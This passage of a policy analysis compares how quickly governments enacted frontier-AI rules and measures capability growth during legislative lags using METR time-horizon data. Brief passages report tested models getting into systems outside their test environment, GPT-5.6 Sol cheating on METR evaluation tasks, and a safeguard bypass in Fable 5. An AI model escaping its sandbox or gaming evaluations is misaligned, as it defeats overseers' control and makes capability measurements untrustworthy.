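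Newsom commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and recommended more transparency. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. Since it took effect on 1 January 2026, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

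SB 53 took 265 days to draft, but other start dates are defensible. California took 600 days to get a frontier AI law if the count starts at the introduction of SB 1047, or about 12 weeks if it starts in July 2025, when Wiener added the transparency duties to a bill that had mainly been about whistleblowers and public computing.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. Members introduced it in March 2025 and the legislature passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the California law. It applies from January 2027 and will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. An early version required evaluations by outside experts, but legislators dropped that requirement after strong opposition. California legislators added the same requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before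 the final vote.

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Illinois's SB 315, which the state had recently approved when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026, is a partial exception because it requires outside audits. The finding is also a little circular, because companies wrote their safety frameworks while governments were pressing for them, a process CSIS itself calls a "coevolution".

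A state can also pass a law quickly and then delay applying it. Colorado's AI Act, which requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, went from introduction to signature in 37 days in spring 2024. Its duties were to take effect in February 2026, but Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that legislators postponed them to June 2026 at the earliest. The delay between signature and application was therefore at least 25 months, about twenty times as long as the bill took to pass.

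U.S. states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Most of those laws do not concern frontier models. More than half of the states, for instance, now have laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign material.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In an executive order signed on 11 December, President Trump called for federal legislation to override state rules, set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding (summarised by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

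### Federal orders, 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed the first major federal instrument on frontier AI on 30 October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's launch. Most of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) instructed government agencies, but one part bound companies. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 and directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests, starting within 90 days. The department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it.

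Trump's administration resisted AI regulation until April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and others in the White House opposed the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

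Trump planned to sign a milder order on 21 May but withdrew it because he worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawfare, a national security law site, called the draft about as mild as a serious government response could be. It would have given the government 90 days to review a model. The investor David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, got the review period cut to 30 days and helped keep the scheme voluntary, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Trump signed the new version on 2 June.

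The order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409. It gave agencies 60 days to do two things:

- develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models"
- design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners

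The order's tests concern cyber capabilities, so the ability to help somebody build a biological weapon would not by itself bring a model under the order. The 30 days fall before the model's release to selected partners, who may have it for some time before the public does. The text also rules out using this part as authority for compulsory licensing or prior approval.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it. No one outside the government and a few companies can measure the application lag of a secret framework.

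In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center doubts that the agencies can do the testing well. One of the three agencies in charge, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff under Trump. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the tests aren't finished within the 30 days.

### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited what Fable could do in cybersecurity.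 The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

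On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events show the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen what the government could do to a model. The think tank is critical of Trump, and OpenAI did not say that it felt threatened. Still, OpenAI had planned an open launch and waited 12 days for permission that no published rule required, which is a short regulatory delay.

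It is less clear whether these events count as quick law. The Commerce Department used a power that Congress had granted for controlling exports, and it did not release the evidence it acted on. The order could immediately keep foreigners away from a dangerous model, but it set no standard that other developers could read and follow.

### The White House Accord and the 2026 elections

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page accord sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to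 assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

The companies also agreed to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed cases in which models being tested got into systems outside the test environment. The Accord followed those disclosures by only weeks to a few months, but it created no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

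At first the Accord had no deadlines either. Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines 65 days later, on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held the board meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without having been audited.

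The Accord came five weeks before the congressional elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Democrats won both houses on 3 November and take control in January 2027.

The elections changed who can investigate, but so far they have not changed any AI rule. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects hearings and subpoenas, which could make the unpublished framework public. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the AI policy publication Transformer (2026) judged that strong legislation had become much more likely. Trump can still veto such legislation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

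The elections also affect existing proposals, because any bill that the old Congress has not passed by early January expires. The official drafting time of a federal law passed in 2027 would therefore leave out years of earlier argument, as with the law on genetic discrimination. One existing proposal, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), is a Republican draft of a federal AI law dated 2 June, the same day as the executive order.

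### China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, while Chinese companies were preparing rivals to ChatGPT. It issued the final version with six other agencies 90 days later, on 10 July, and the measures took effect 36 days after that, on 15 August. This was eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch and before EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act.

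China's measures require companies to respect intellectual property and personal data, label generated images and video, and exclude content the state prohibits, such as calls to overthrow it. Services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they barely address the catastrophic risks that concern California lawmakers.

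China's regulators moved quickly partly because they could rely on three existing statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. They had also issued rules on synthetic content on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, and those rules mentioned automated dialogue and writing. On a strict count, China's enactment lag for chatbots is therefore negative.

The regulator moved quickly but still took account of objections. The April draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could have done. The July version required only effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it exempted research and internal business use. Companies still had to wait for approval. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August.

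China has been much slower with a general statute. The cabinet listed an AI law in its 2023 legislative plan, but the law has not appeared. ifeng (2026) reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* that the national planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, but such an announcement does not begin the drafting of a law.

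### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea has a general AI statute. Members of its National Assembly proposed the first version in 2020, but the bill expired when that assembly's term ended. The next assembly merged 19 bills and passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, about seven months after first meeting. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after its promulgation. It covers high-impact uses, AI-generated content and the safety of the largest models. However, the highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

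Japan's government submitted an AI bill on 28 February 2025, and parliament passed it on 28 May. The law was fully in force by September. It mainly promotes AI research and use, and it contains no penalties. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful cases, give advice and publish what it finds.

Britain created an AI safety institution first and postponed legislation. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, and developers give the institute access to models by agreement. In July 2024 a new government promised legislation for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In the meantime, it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

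### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not mention chatbots. Its president signed the order alone under an urgent procedure, and his colleagues confirmed it afterwards.

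The case is a fair test of the argument that existing law already covers new technology. The Garante found four apparent violations. OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, and it had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and OpenAI did not check whether users were children. Ten days earlier, a software error had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations.

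OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after publishing a privacy notice, adding an age declaration and giving people a form to object to the use of their data for training. The Italian regulator obtained these changes within a month using its existing powers, without an AI law.

OpenAI did not have to delete or retrain the model. European authorities did not agree on general guidance about the legal basis for training until December 2024. That month the Garante announced a €15 million fine, nearly 21 months after its first order, and OpenAI appealed. Existing law therefore produced a quick interim measure but a slow decision, which is broadly consistent with Marchant's complaint about courts.

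The authority had no power over other harms, and the EU needed the AI Act to address them. Data protection law applies when a company handles information about identifiable people. It does not let a regulator investigate whether a model can help a criminal write malicious software, whether thieves could steal its weights, or whether its developer could keep control of it.

The Garante's success in 2023 depended on OpenAI having no headquarters in the EU, which allowed any national authority to act. OpenAI then made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users, and Ireland's regulator took the lead from February 2024. The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, which also had no European base. It blocked the company's chatbot on 30 January 2025, ten days after the release of the R1 model.

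### Why the fast instruments were fast

The table gives no drafting time for executive orders, regulators' orders or pledges because they have no formal proposal. For the voluntary schemes, the application lag ends at the first agreed deadlines.

| Instrument | Drafting time | Application lag | Binding on developers? | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 38 months | 14 months | Yes | All such models, with more duties for the most capable |
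| California SB 53 | 9 months | 3 months | Yes | Catastrophic risks from a few large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | 9 months | 12 months | Yes | Much the same |
| Colorado AI Act | 5 weeks | 25 months or more | Yes | Discrimination in high-risk uses |
| Chinese generative AI measures | 3 months | 5 weeks | Yes | Services open to the Chinese public |
| South Korean AI Basic Act | 8 months in the second assembly | 12 months | Yes, with small fines | Broad |
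| Japanese AI law | 3 months | Up to 3 months | No penalties | Broad |
| US order of 2023 | none | 3 months | Only the reporting duty | Largest models |
| US order of 2026 | none | 2 months | No | Cyber capabilities |
| White House Accord | none | 3 to 4 months | No | Six companies |
| Commerce Department order | none | none | Yes | Two models from one company |
| Italian order | none | none | Yes | One chatbot's use of personal data |

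An authority can evidently act fast without giving up enforcement. The two quickest instruments, from Italy and the Commerce Department, were binding, and so were China's measures. Other fast instruments included the Accord and the framework of August 2026, which were voluntary, and Japan's law, which has no penalties. Being voluntary probably mattered most in Washington, where the president disliked regulation, so the alternative to a voluntary order was no order.

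Narrow scope explains more, particularly about the application lag. The Italian order dealt with one company's data, and SB 53 applies to a handful of developers. Colorado's law covers thousands of employers, lenders and software companies. Legislators can write a broad law quickly if they leave the difficulties for later. Colorado's law passed faster than any other statute in the table, but legislators then postponed it because so many of those affected said they could not comply in time. The EU had the same trouble with its high-risk duties and much less with its rules for frontier models.

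Agreement with industry made it more likely that a law would survive and could apply soon, but it had little effect on how long the legislature took. SB 1047 was the tougher Californian bill, yet it passed both houses slightly faster than SB 53. The state's legislative calendar largely determines how long bills take, since those that miss the final deadline fail. Industry opposition did not slow SB 1047 in the legislature, but it contributed to the governor's veto, after which the state had to start again. SB 53 could apply soon after it was enacted because the leading developers had already published safety frameworks and only needed to adapt them. Industry agreement is not essential, however, since China and Italy adopted their rules even though companies in both countries would have preferred weaker ones.

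The fourth explanation, an executive with few checks, best fits the fastest cases. Stopping Fable 5 required no legislative majority, and the Cyberspace Administration did not need a vote in China's legislature. The lack of checks also makes these measures easy to reverse. Trump abandoned one order on the day he was due to sign it and revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. By contrast, SB 53 is still in force despite a year of federal opposition to state AI laws.

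An executive who faces few checks can also act on weak evidence. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for 18 days because of a flaw whose seriousness outsiders still cannot judge. OSHA's long search for evidence is frustrating when workers are exposed to silica dust, but a regulator that must prove its case in public is less likely to shut down a product by mistake or to punish a company it is quarrelling with. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the Brennan Center notes that the order raised questions about whether the two were connected. The administration's allies denied that they were.

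There are only about a dozen instruments, and they differ in almost every respect, so nobody can separate these causes properly. But the fast binding actions by executives and regulators all used authority that a legislature had granted earlier, as the SEC did after the 2010 crash. The Garante acted four months after ChatGPT's launch, but the regulation it enforced had taken more than six years from proposal to application. The Commerce Department relied on export control law, and Biden's reporting duty relied on a statute from the Korean War. None of these powers was designed for frontier AI, so each covered only the part of the problem that involved personal data, foreign users or national defence.

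## Comparing the lags in calendar time and against AI progress

Governments have taken fewer years to make laws for large language models than they took for social media, IVF or computer intrusion. But they look much slower relative to the technology's progress, because the length of tasks that AI can finish may grow many times over while legislators draft one law.

### The lags in years

Each count in the table starts at a technology's first public success or launch, except in the last column. For AI, the count starts at the release of GPT-3 in June 2020, because companies soon began to build products on it. The last column counts from mass use, defined as a tenth of American homes for computers, 14% of American adults for the web, and 100 million users for Facebook and ChatGPT. The biotechnology cases have no comparable date.

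| Law | Start of the count | Years to adoption | Years until duties applied | Years from mass use to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British rules on recombinant DNA, 1978 | First experiments, 1973 | under 4.8 | 4.8 | |
| EU directives on engineered organisms, 1990 | First experiments, 1973 | 16.4 | 17.9 | |
| British IVF Act, 1990 | First birth, 1978 | 12.3 | 13.0 | |
| Chinese ban on implanting edited embryos, 2020 | CRISPR, 2012 | 8.5 | 8.7 | |
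| US computer crime statute, 1984 | Scherr's printout, 1962 | 22 | 22 | none (law came first) |
| US children's privacy law, 1998 | The web, 1991 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| German Network Enforcement Act, 2017 | Facebook, 2004 | 13.6 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| EU Digital Services Act, 2022 | Facebook, 2004 | 18.7 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| UK Online Safety Act, 2023 | Facebook, 2004 | 19.7 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Chinese generative AI measures, 2023 | GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
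| EU AI Act (general-purpose models), 2024 | GPT-3, 2020 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| South Korean AI Basic Act, 2024 | GPT-3, 2020 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | GPT-3, 2020 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 2.7 |

The AI laws took three to five years, and most of the older ones took seven to twenty-two. Only the British rules on recombinant DNA were about as quick. Section 230 would also count as fast, at 4.5 years from the web's launch, except that it protected companies instead of restraining them.

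An earlier start date would make the lag longer. In 2012 a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, which persuaded much of the field to switch to the method behind today's models. The AI Act came almost 12 years later, a lag about as long as that of the British law on IVF. GPT-3 is the better starting point for rules about general-purpose models, but it also makes legislators look faster.

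The EU was quicker to regulate AI than social media because it proposed a law sooner. The Commission proposed the AI Act ten months after GPT-3's launch, whereas it proposed the Digital Services Act nearly 17 years after Facebook's. The EU then spent longer on the AI Act, taking 38 months compared with 22 for the Digital Services Act. The early proposal was partly luck, since the Commission did not have language models in mind when it made it.

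### Cases chosen because the law was late

The lags for the older cases in the table are probably longer than is typical. These cases are well documented largely because somebody complained about them, and few people write the history of a technology that legislators dealt with in good time. The AI cases have a different bias, because they include only governments that have legislated. They leave out the US Congress, which has still passed no statute on frontier models six and a half years after GPT-3.

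Both biases make AI law look faster than it is. The table is therefore weak evidence that AI law is faster than usual, but it also doesn't support the common claim that AI law is unusually slow. A fair test would first list new technologies, including those that never needed a law, and then look up whether and when each got one.

Failure First, a research project on the safety of robots and other AI systems, has tried to measure the lag more systematically. Its Governance Lag Index covers 90 AI failures and weaknesses from 2013 to early 2026. For each one, it records when someone first publicly documented the problem, when a non-binding framework acknowledged it, when a binding law covered it, and when a regulator became able to enforce that law. The lag runs from the first of these dates to the last.

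Only nine of the 90 events have reached enforcement. Their median lag is 2,032 days, or about 5.6 years. The longest, at 3,008 days, concerns racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The shortest, at 65 days, ended in a recall after a Waymo driverless car had a near miss with a school bus.

The median is not very informative because it leaves out the 81 problems that are still pending. A survival curve like those for American rulemaking would include them, but on these data it would probably never fall to 50%, so it would not give a median either. Similarly, the median survival time in a drug trial cannot yet be estimated if only a tenth of the patients have died.

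Failure First also compares its 5.6-year lag for AI with the 12 to 36 months a manufacturer waits for approval of a new type of aircraft, and concludes that AI governance is slower than aviation governance. But the wait for approval is a delay caused by regulation. The matching figure for aviation would be the 22 years between the Wrights' first flight and the first American aviation statute.

Another problem is that the index sometimes tests for enforcement against one particular attack. It records no enforcement against prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks an AI system into following an attacker's instructions, because no regulator specifically targets it. That resembles the complaint about the missing law of churns. Failure First replies that general frameworks give only "the appearance of coverage", and cites four cases in which a framework predated the attack but did not anticipate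 it. The reply is partly persuasive, since a regulator without staff or procedures can do little with a general power.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* sets a stricter rule for when a lag ends. A response counts only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or delivers money or other material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count, so the White House Accord would not have ended an American lag. The paper also calls for measuring the share of deployments regulators can see, because a government could respond within weeks to the few robots it knows about and still be far behind.

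### Doublings during a lag

Neither of these indicators shows how far the technology moved while governments were responding. For that, suppose a lag lasts L and some measure of AI doubles every d. The measure then grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

before the lag ends. With a doubling time of seven months, the 38 months that the EU spent drafting the AI Act contain 5.4 doublings, a factor of about 43.

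The seven-month figure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. METR pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by the average time of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

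A two-hour horizon means that the model has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours are the person's working time, and agents usually finish several times faster. Plotting the horizons of leading models against their release dates gives the doubling time.

The estimated doubling time depends on which years the trend covers. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took a slightly later figure from METR's data file of 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days). The table applies three of these rates to the drafting times of several laws.

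| Drafting time | Growth at 196 days | Growth at 129 days | Growth at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese generative AI measures, 90 days | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| EU amendment of 2026, 231 days | 2.3 times | 3.5 times | 6 times |
| California SB 53, 265 days | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 8 times |
| Average EU law, 20 months | 9 times | 26 times | 115 times |
| EU AI Act, 1,149 days | 58 times | 480 times | 7,700 times |

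These factors are very sensitive to d. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, and that rounding alone lowers the AI Act's factor from 58 to 43. Across the confidence interval around 129 days, the factor ranges from about 155 to 2,100.

For the AI Act, the first column is closest to what happened, because drafting began in 2021 and the faster rates describe later years. The 129-day column is more useful for a law proposed now. To keep growth during drafting to a factor of four, legislators would have to finish within two doublings, or 258 days. California's legislature roughly did that with SB 53.

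The application lag can matter as much as the drafting. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released a month before the EU signed the AI Act, had a horizon of five or six minutes. GPT-5, released the week the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, had a horizon of about three and a half hours. That is roughly a fortyfold increase in almost 15 months, as much as the simple calculation gives for the whole drafting period. Comparing two models is noisy, though, and a slightly later starting model would have made the increase smaller.

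Applying the same calculation to the internet can test whether AI is a special case. In Marchant's counts, the number of internet hosts doubled about every 15 months. At that rate, the internet grew about fiftyfold between the web's launch and the American children's privacy law. At METR's long-run rate, AI's time horizon grew about 180-fold between GPT-3 and the AI Act. The EU took little more than half as long as Congress, but the technology changed more in that time. The comparison is loose because one figure counts machines and the other measures task length.

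### A benchmark that filled up in 14 months

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it.

| Model | Approximate date | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | July 2025 | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% |
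| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% |

The second score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the third from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's announcement of the last model, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the model's score to 98% and calls the tier saturated.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 questions and their solutions, which might have helped its models. The March 2026 scores show no such advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 questions and 55% of the ones Epoch AI had held back, a difference that could be due to chance.

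The whole rise took 14 months, while an average EU law that passes at first reading takes 17. If the Commission had proposed special duties in July 2025 for any model scoring above 50% on Tier 4, they would have applied to no existing model. By the time an average law passed, the leading models would have scored so far above the threshold that the test could no longer distinguish between them.

The benchmark does not fit the doubling formula, because a score cannot exceed 100%. Solving mathematics problems does not need regulating either, but the benchmark illustrates how quickly a number in a statute can become outdated. Even a two-year revision lag would be too long for a statutory number based on a score like this.

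### How much weight the doubling time can bear

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in how long people take. METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The uncertainty in the horizons doesn't affect the calculation here, which uses only the doubling time. Still, because the doubling time d is in the exponent, making it 10% longer or shorter than 129 days changes the factor for the AI Act's drafting time from 480 to about 270 or 950.

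Some doublings also represent more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth around 2024 was in that easy range, so the fortyfold increase before the AI Act's duties applied overstates the improvement. Later growth has been above 30 minutes, where each doubling is harder.

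The most recent models have been difficult to measure. METR warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its older task set, which has few tasks that long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

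*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR has since added. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, although the best recent models came much closer to an acceptable standard than those of a year earlier.

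The strongest criticism is that benchmark projections overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these projections with data on how researchers inside OpenAI and Google use AI. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. Naam adds that the actual lengths are growing much more slowly than projected.

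OpenAI published its data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough fit of the kind of curve METR uses to these four numbers suggests why people disagree about the trend. The task length at which agents succeed half the time grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, a doubling time of about five months. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. Four estimates are too few to be sure, but they suggest that AI is getting better at hard tasks faster than it is becoming reliable.

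Whether reliable performance or occasional success matters more depends on the harm a law is meant to prevent. A hospital that relies on AI needs it to be right nearly every time, so slow growth in reliability gives legislators more time. A criminal trying to break into a bank's network can use an unreliable agent, because it can keep trying all night and only has to succeed once.

### Capability and harm

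The factor 2^(L/d) measures how much the facts have changed since the law was drafted, not whether the change made the law worse. A fortyfold increase in task length does not mean forty times as much damage, because most of what longer horizons make possible is useful and existing law already covers a good part of the rest. A numerical threshold may not last through two doublings, but a general standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, can remain suitable through many.

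Harm may also increase in steps. Suppose that a model able to do one-hour hacking tasks is little more than a nuisance, but one able to do 16-hour tasks can break into power stations. Task length has to double four times to get from the first stage to the second. If each doubling takes 196 days, legislators have about 26 months between the two stages. At 129 days they have 17 months, and at 89 days they have less than a year. California and China have drafted AI laws in less time than even the shortest of these periods. The EU took more than 26 months to draft the AI Act, so it would have had to start before the first stage to finish by the second.

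This argument assumes that somebody knows in advance where the dangerous level is. In practice they may not, which is Collingridge's problem.

### Adoption and diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's use spreads much more slowly than its capabilities improve. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and production around it. If AI follows the same course, its effects on society will arrive over decades, and legislators have more time than the doubling figures suggest.

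ChatGPT's fast growth in users is weaker evidence against this than it seems. According to Verfassungsblog, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in a small fraction of the time Facebook needed, and even Instagram took two and a half years. But opening an account takes little effort, and far more people were online when ChatGPT launched in 2022 than when Facebook did in 2004. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

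The diffusion argument is convincing for harms that depend on wide use. A biased hiring tool does more damage when a thousand employers use it than when ten do, so if employers adopt such tools slowly, the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties does less harm. The argument is at least as convincing for robots, because a company has to buy the machine, have it certified and fit it into a workplace. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* accepts all this, but adds that improvements could spread quickly by software update once the machines are in place.

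Some harms can occur with hardly any diffusion of AI. One group with access to a capable model can carry out a cyberattack, regardless of how many hospitals or law firms have adopted AI. The American government worried about this kind of misuse with Fable 5, which had been available to the public for only a short time.

AI companies are also early adopters of their own products. A METR study of Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. If the doubling time halves, the growth factor over a given lag is squared, so 43 becomes roughly 1,850. The estimate covers one company and uses a different measure from the time horizon. But it means slow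 adoption elsewhere in the economy would not necessarily slow the development of the most capable models.

### Half a decade without political control

In 2013, Gwern Branwen argued from the three estimates for hacking, high-frequency trading and self-driving cars that AI could advance from modest to overwhelming ability over five years or more without meaningful political control. Branwen's reason was that political systems respond on the timescale of election cycles. People who study AI risk usually reserve the term "fast takeoff" for a rise that takes days or months. On Branwen's view, five years would be fast in effect, because governments would not react before the rise was over.

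The doubling rates support the idea that a few years is a long time for AI progress. Over five years, AI's time horizon would grow by a factor of about 640 if it doubled every 196 days, and about 18,000 if it doubled every 129 days. Even in the two years between US House elections, it would grow by a factor of about 50 at the faster rate.

On one reading, Branwen's forecast was close to right. In June 2025, five years after GPT-3, no law in force in the United States or the EU required developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks. The EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, and California's in January 2026. The three original estimates were too few and too inconsistent to justify much confidence, so the forecast's accuracy may reflect either Branwen's insight or some luck.

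The forecast was less accurate about control in general. Italy restricted ChatGPT four months after its launch, and China had binding rules for chatbots in force within nine months. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued one order that cut off public access to two of the most capable models. Governments lacked suitable rules for several years, but they could still intervene.

Branwen thought the risk was greatest if the AI made no obvious mistakes, and later events support this. Most of the quick responses followed visible events such as a share crash, a data leak or a flood of sexual images. The American government became interested in licensing models only after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. Progress that stays inside a company and causes no scandal would give officials much less reason to act.

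Governments can learn more about AI companies than they could in 2013. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models, and California requires companies to report serious incidents. But outsiders still know little about the pace of research inside the leading companies. The most direct evidence is the METR study of Anthropic, and Naam complains that Anthropic had METR redact the study's most compelling parts.

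## Proposals to speed up law or slow down technology

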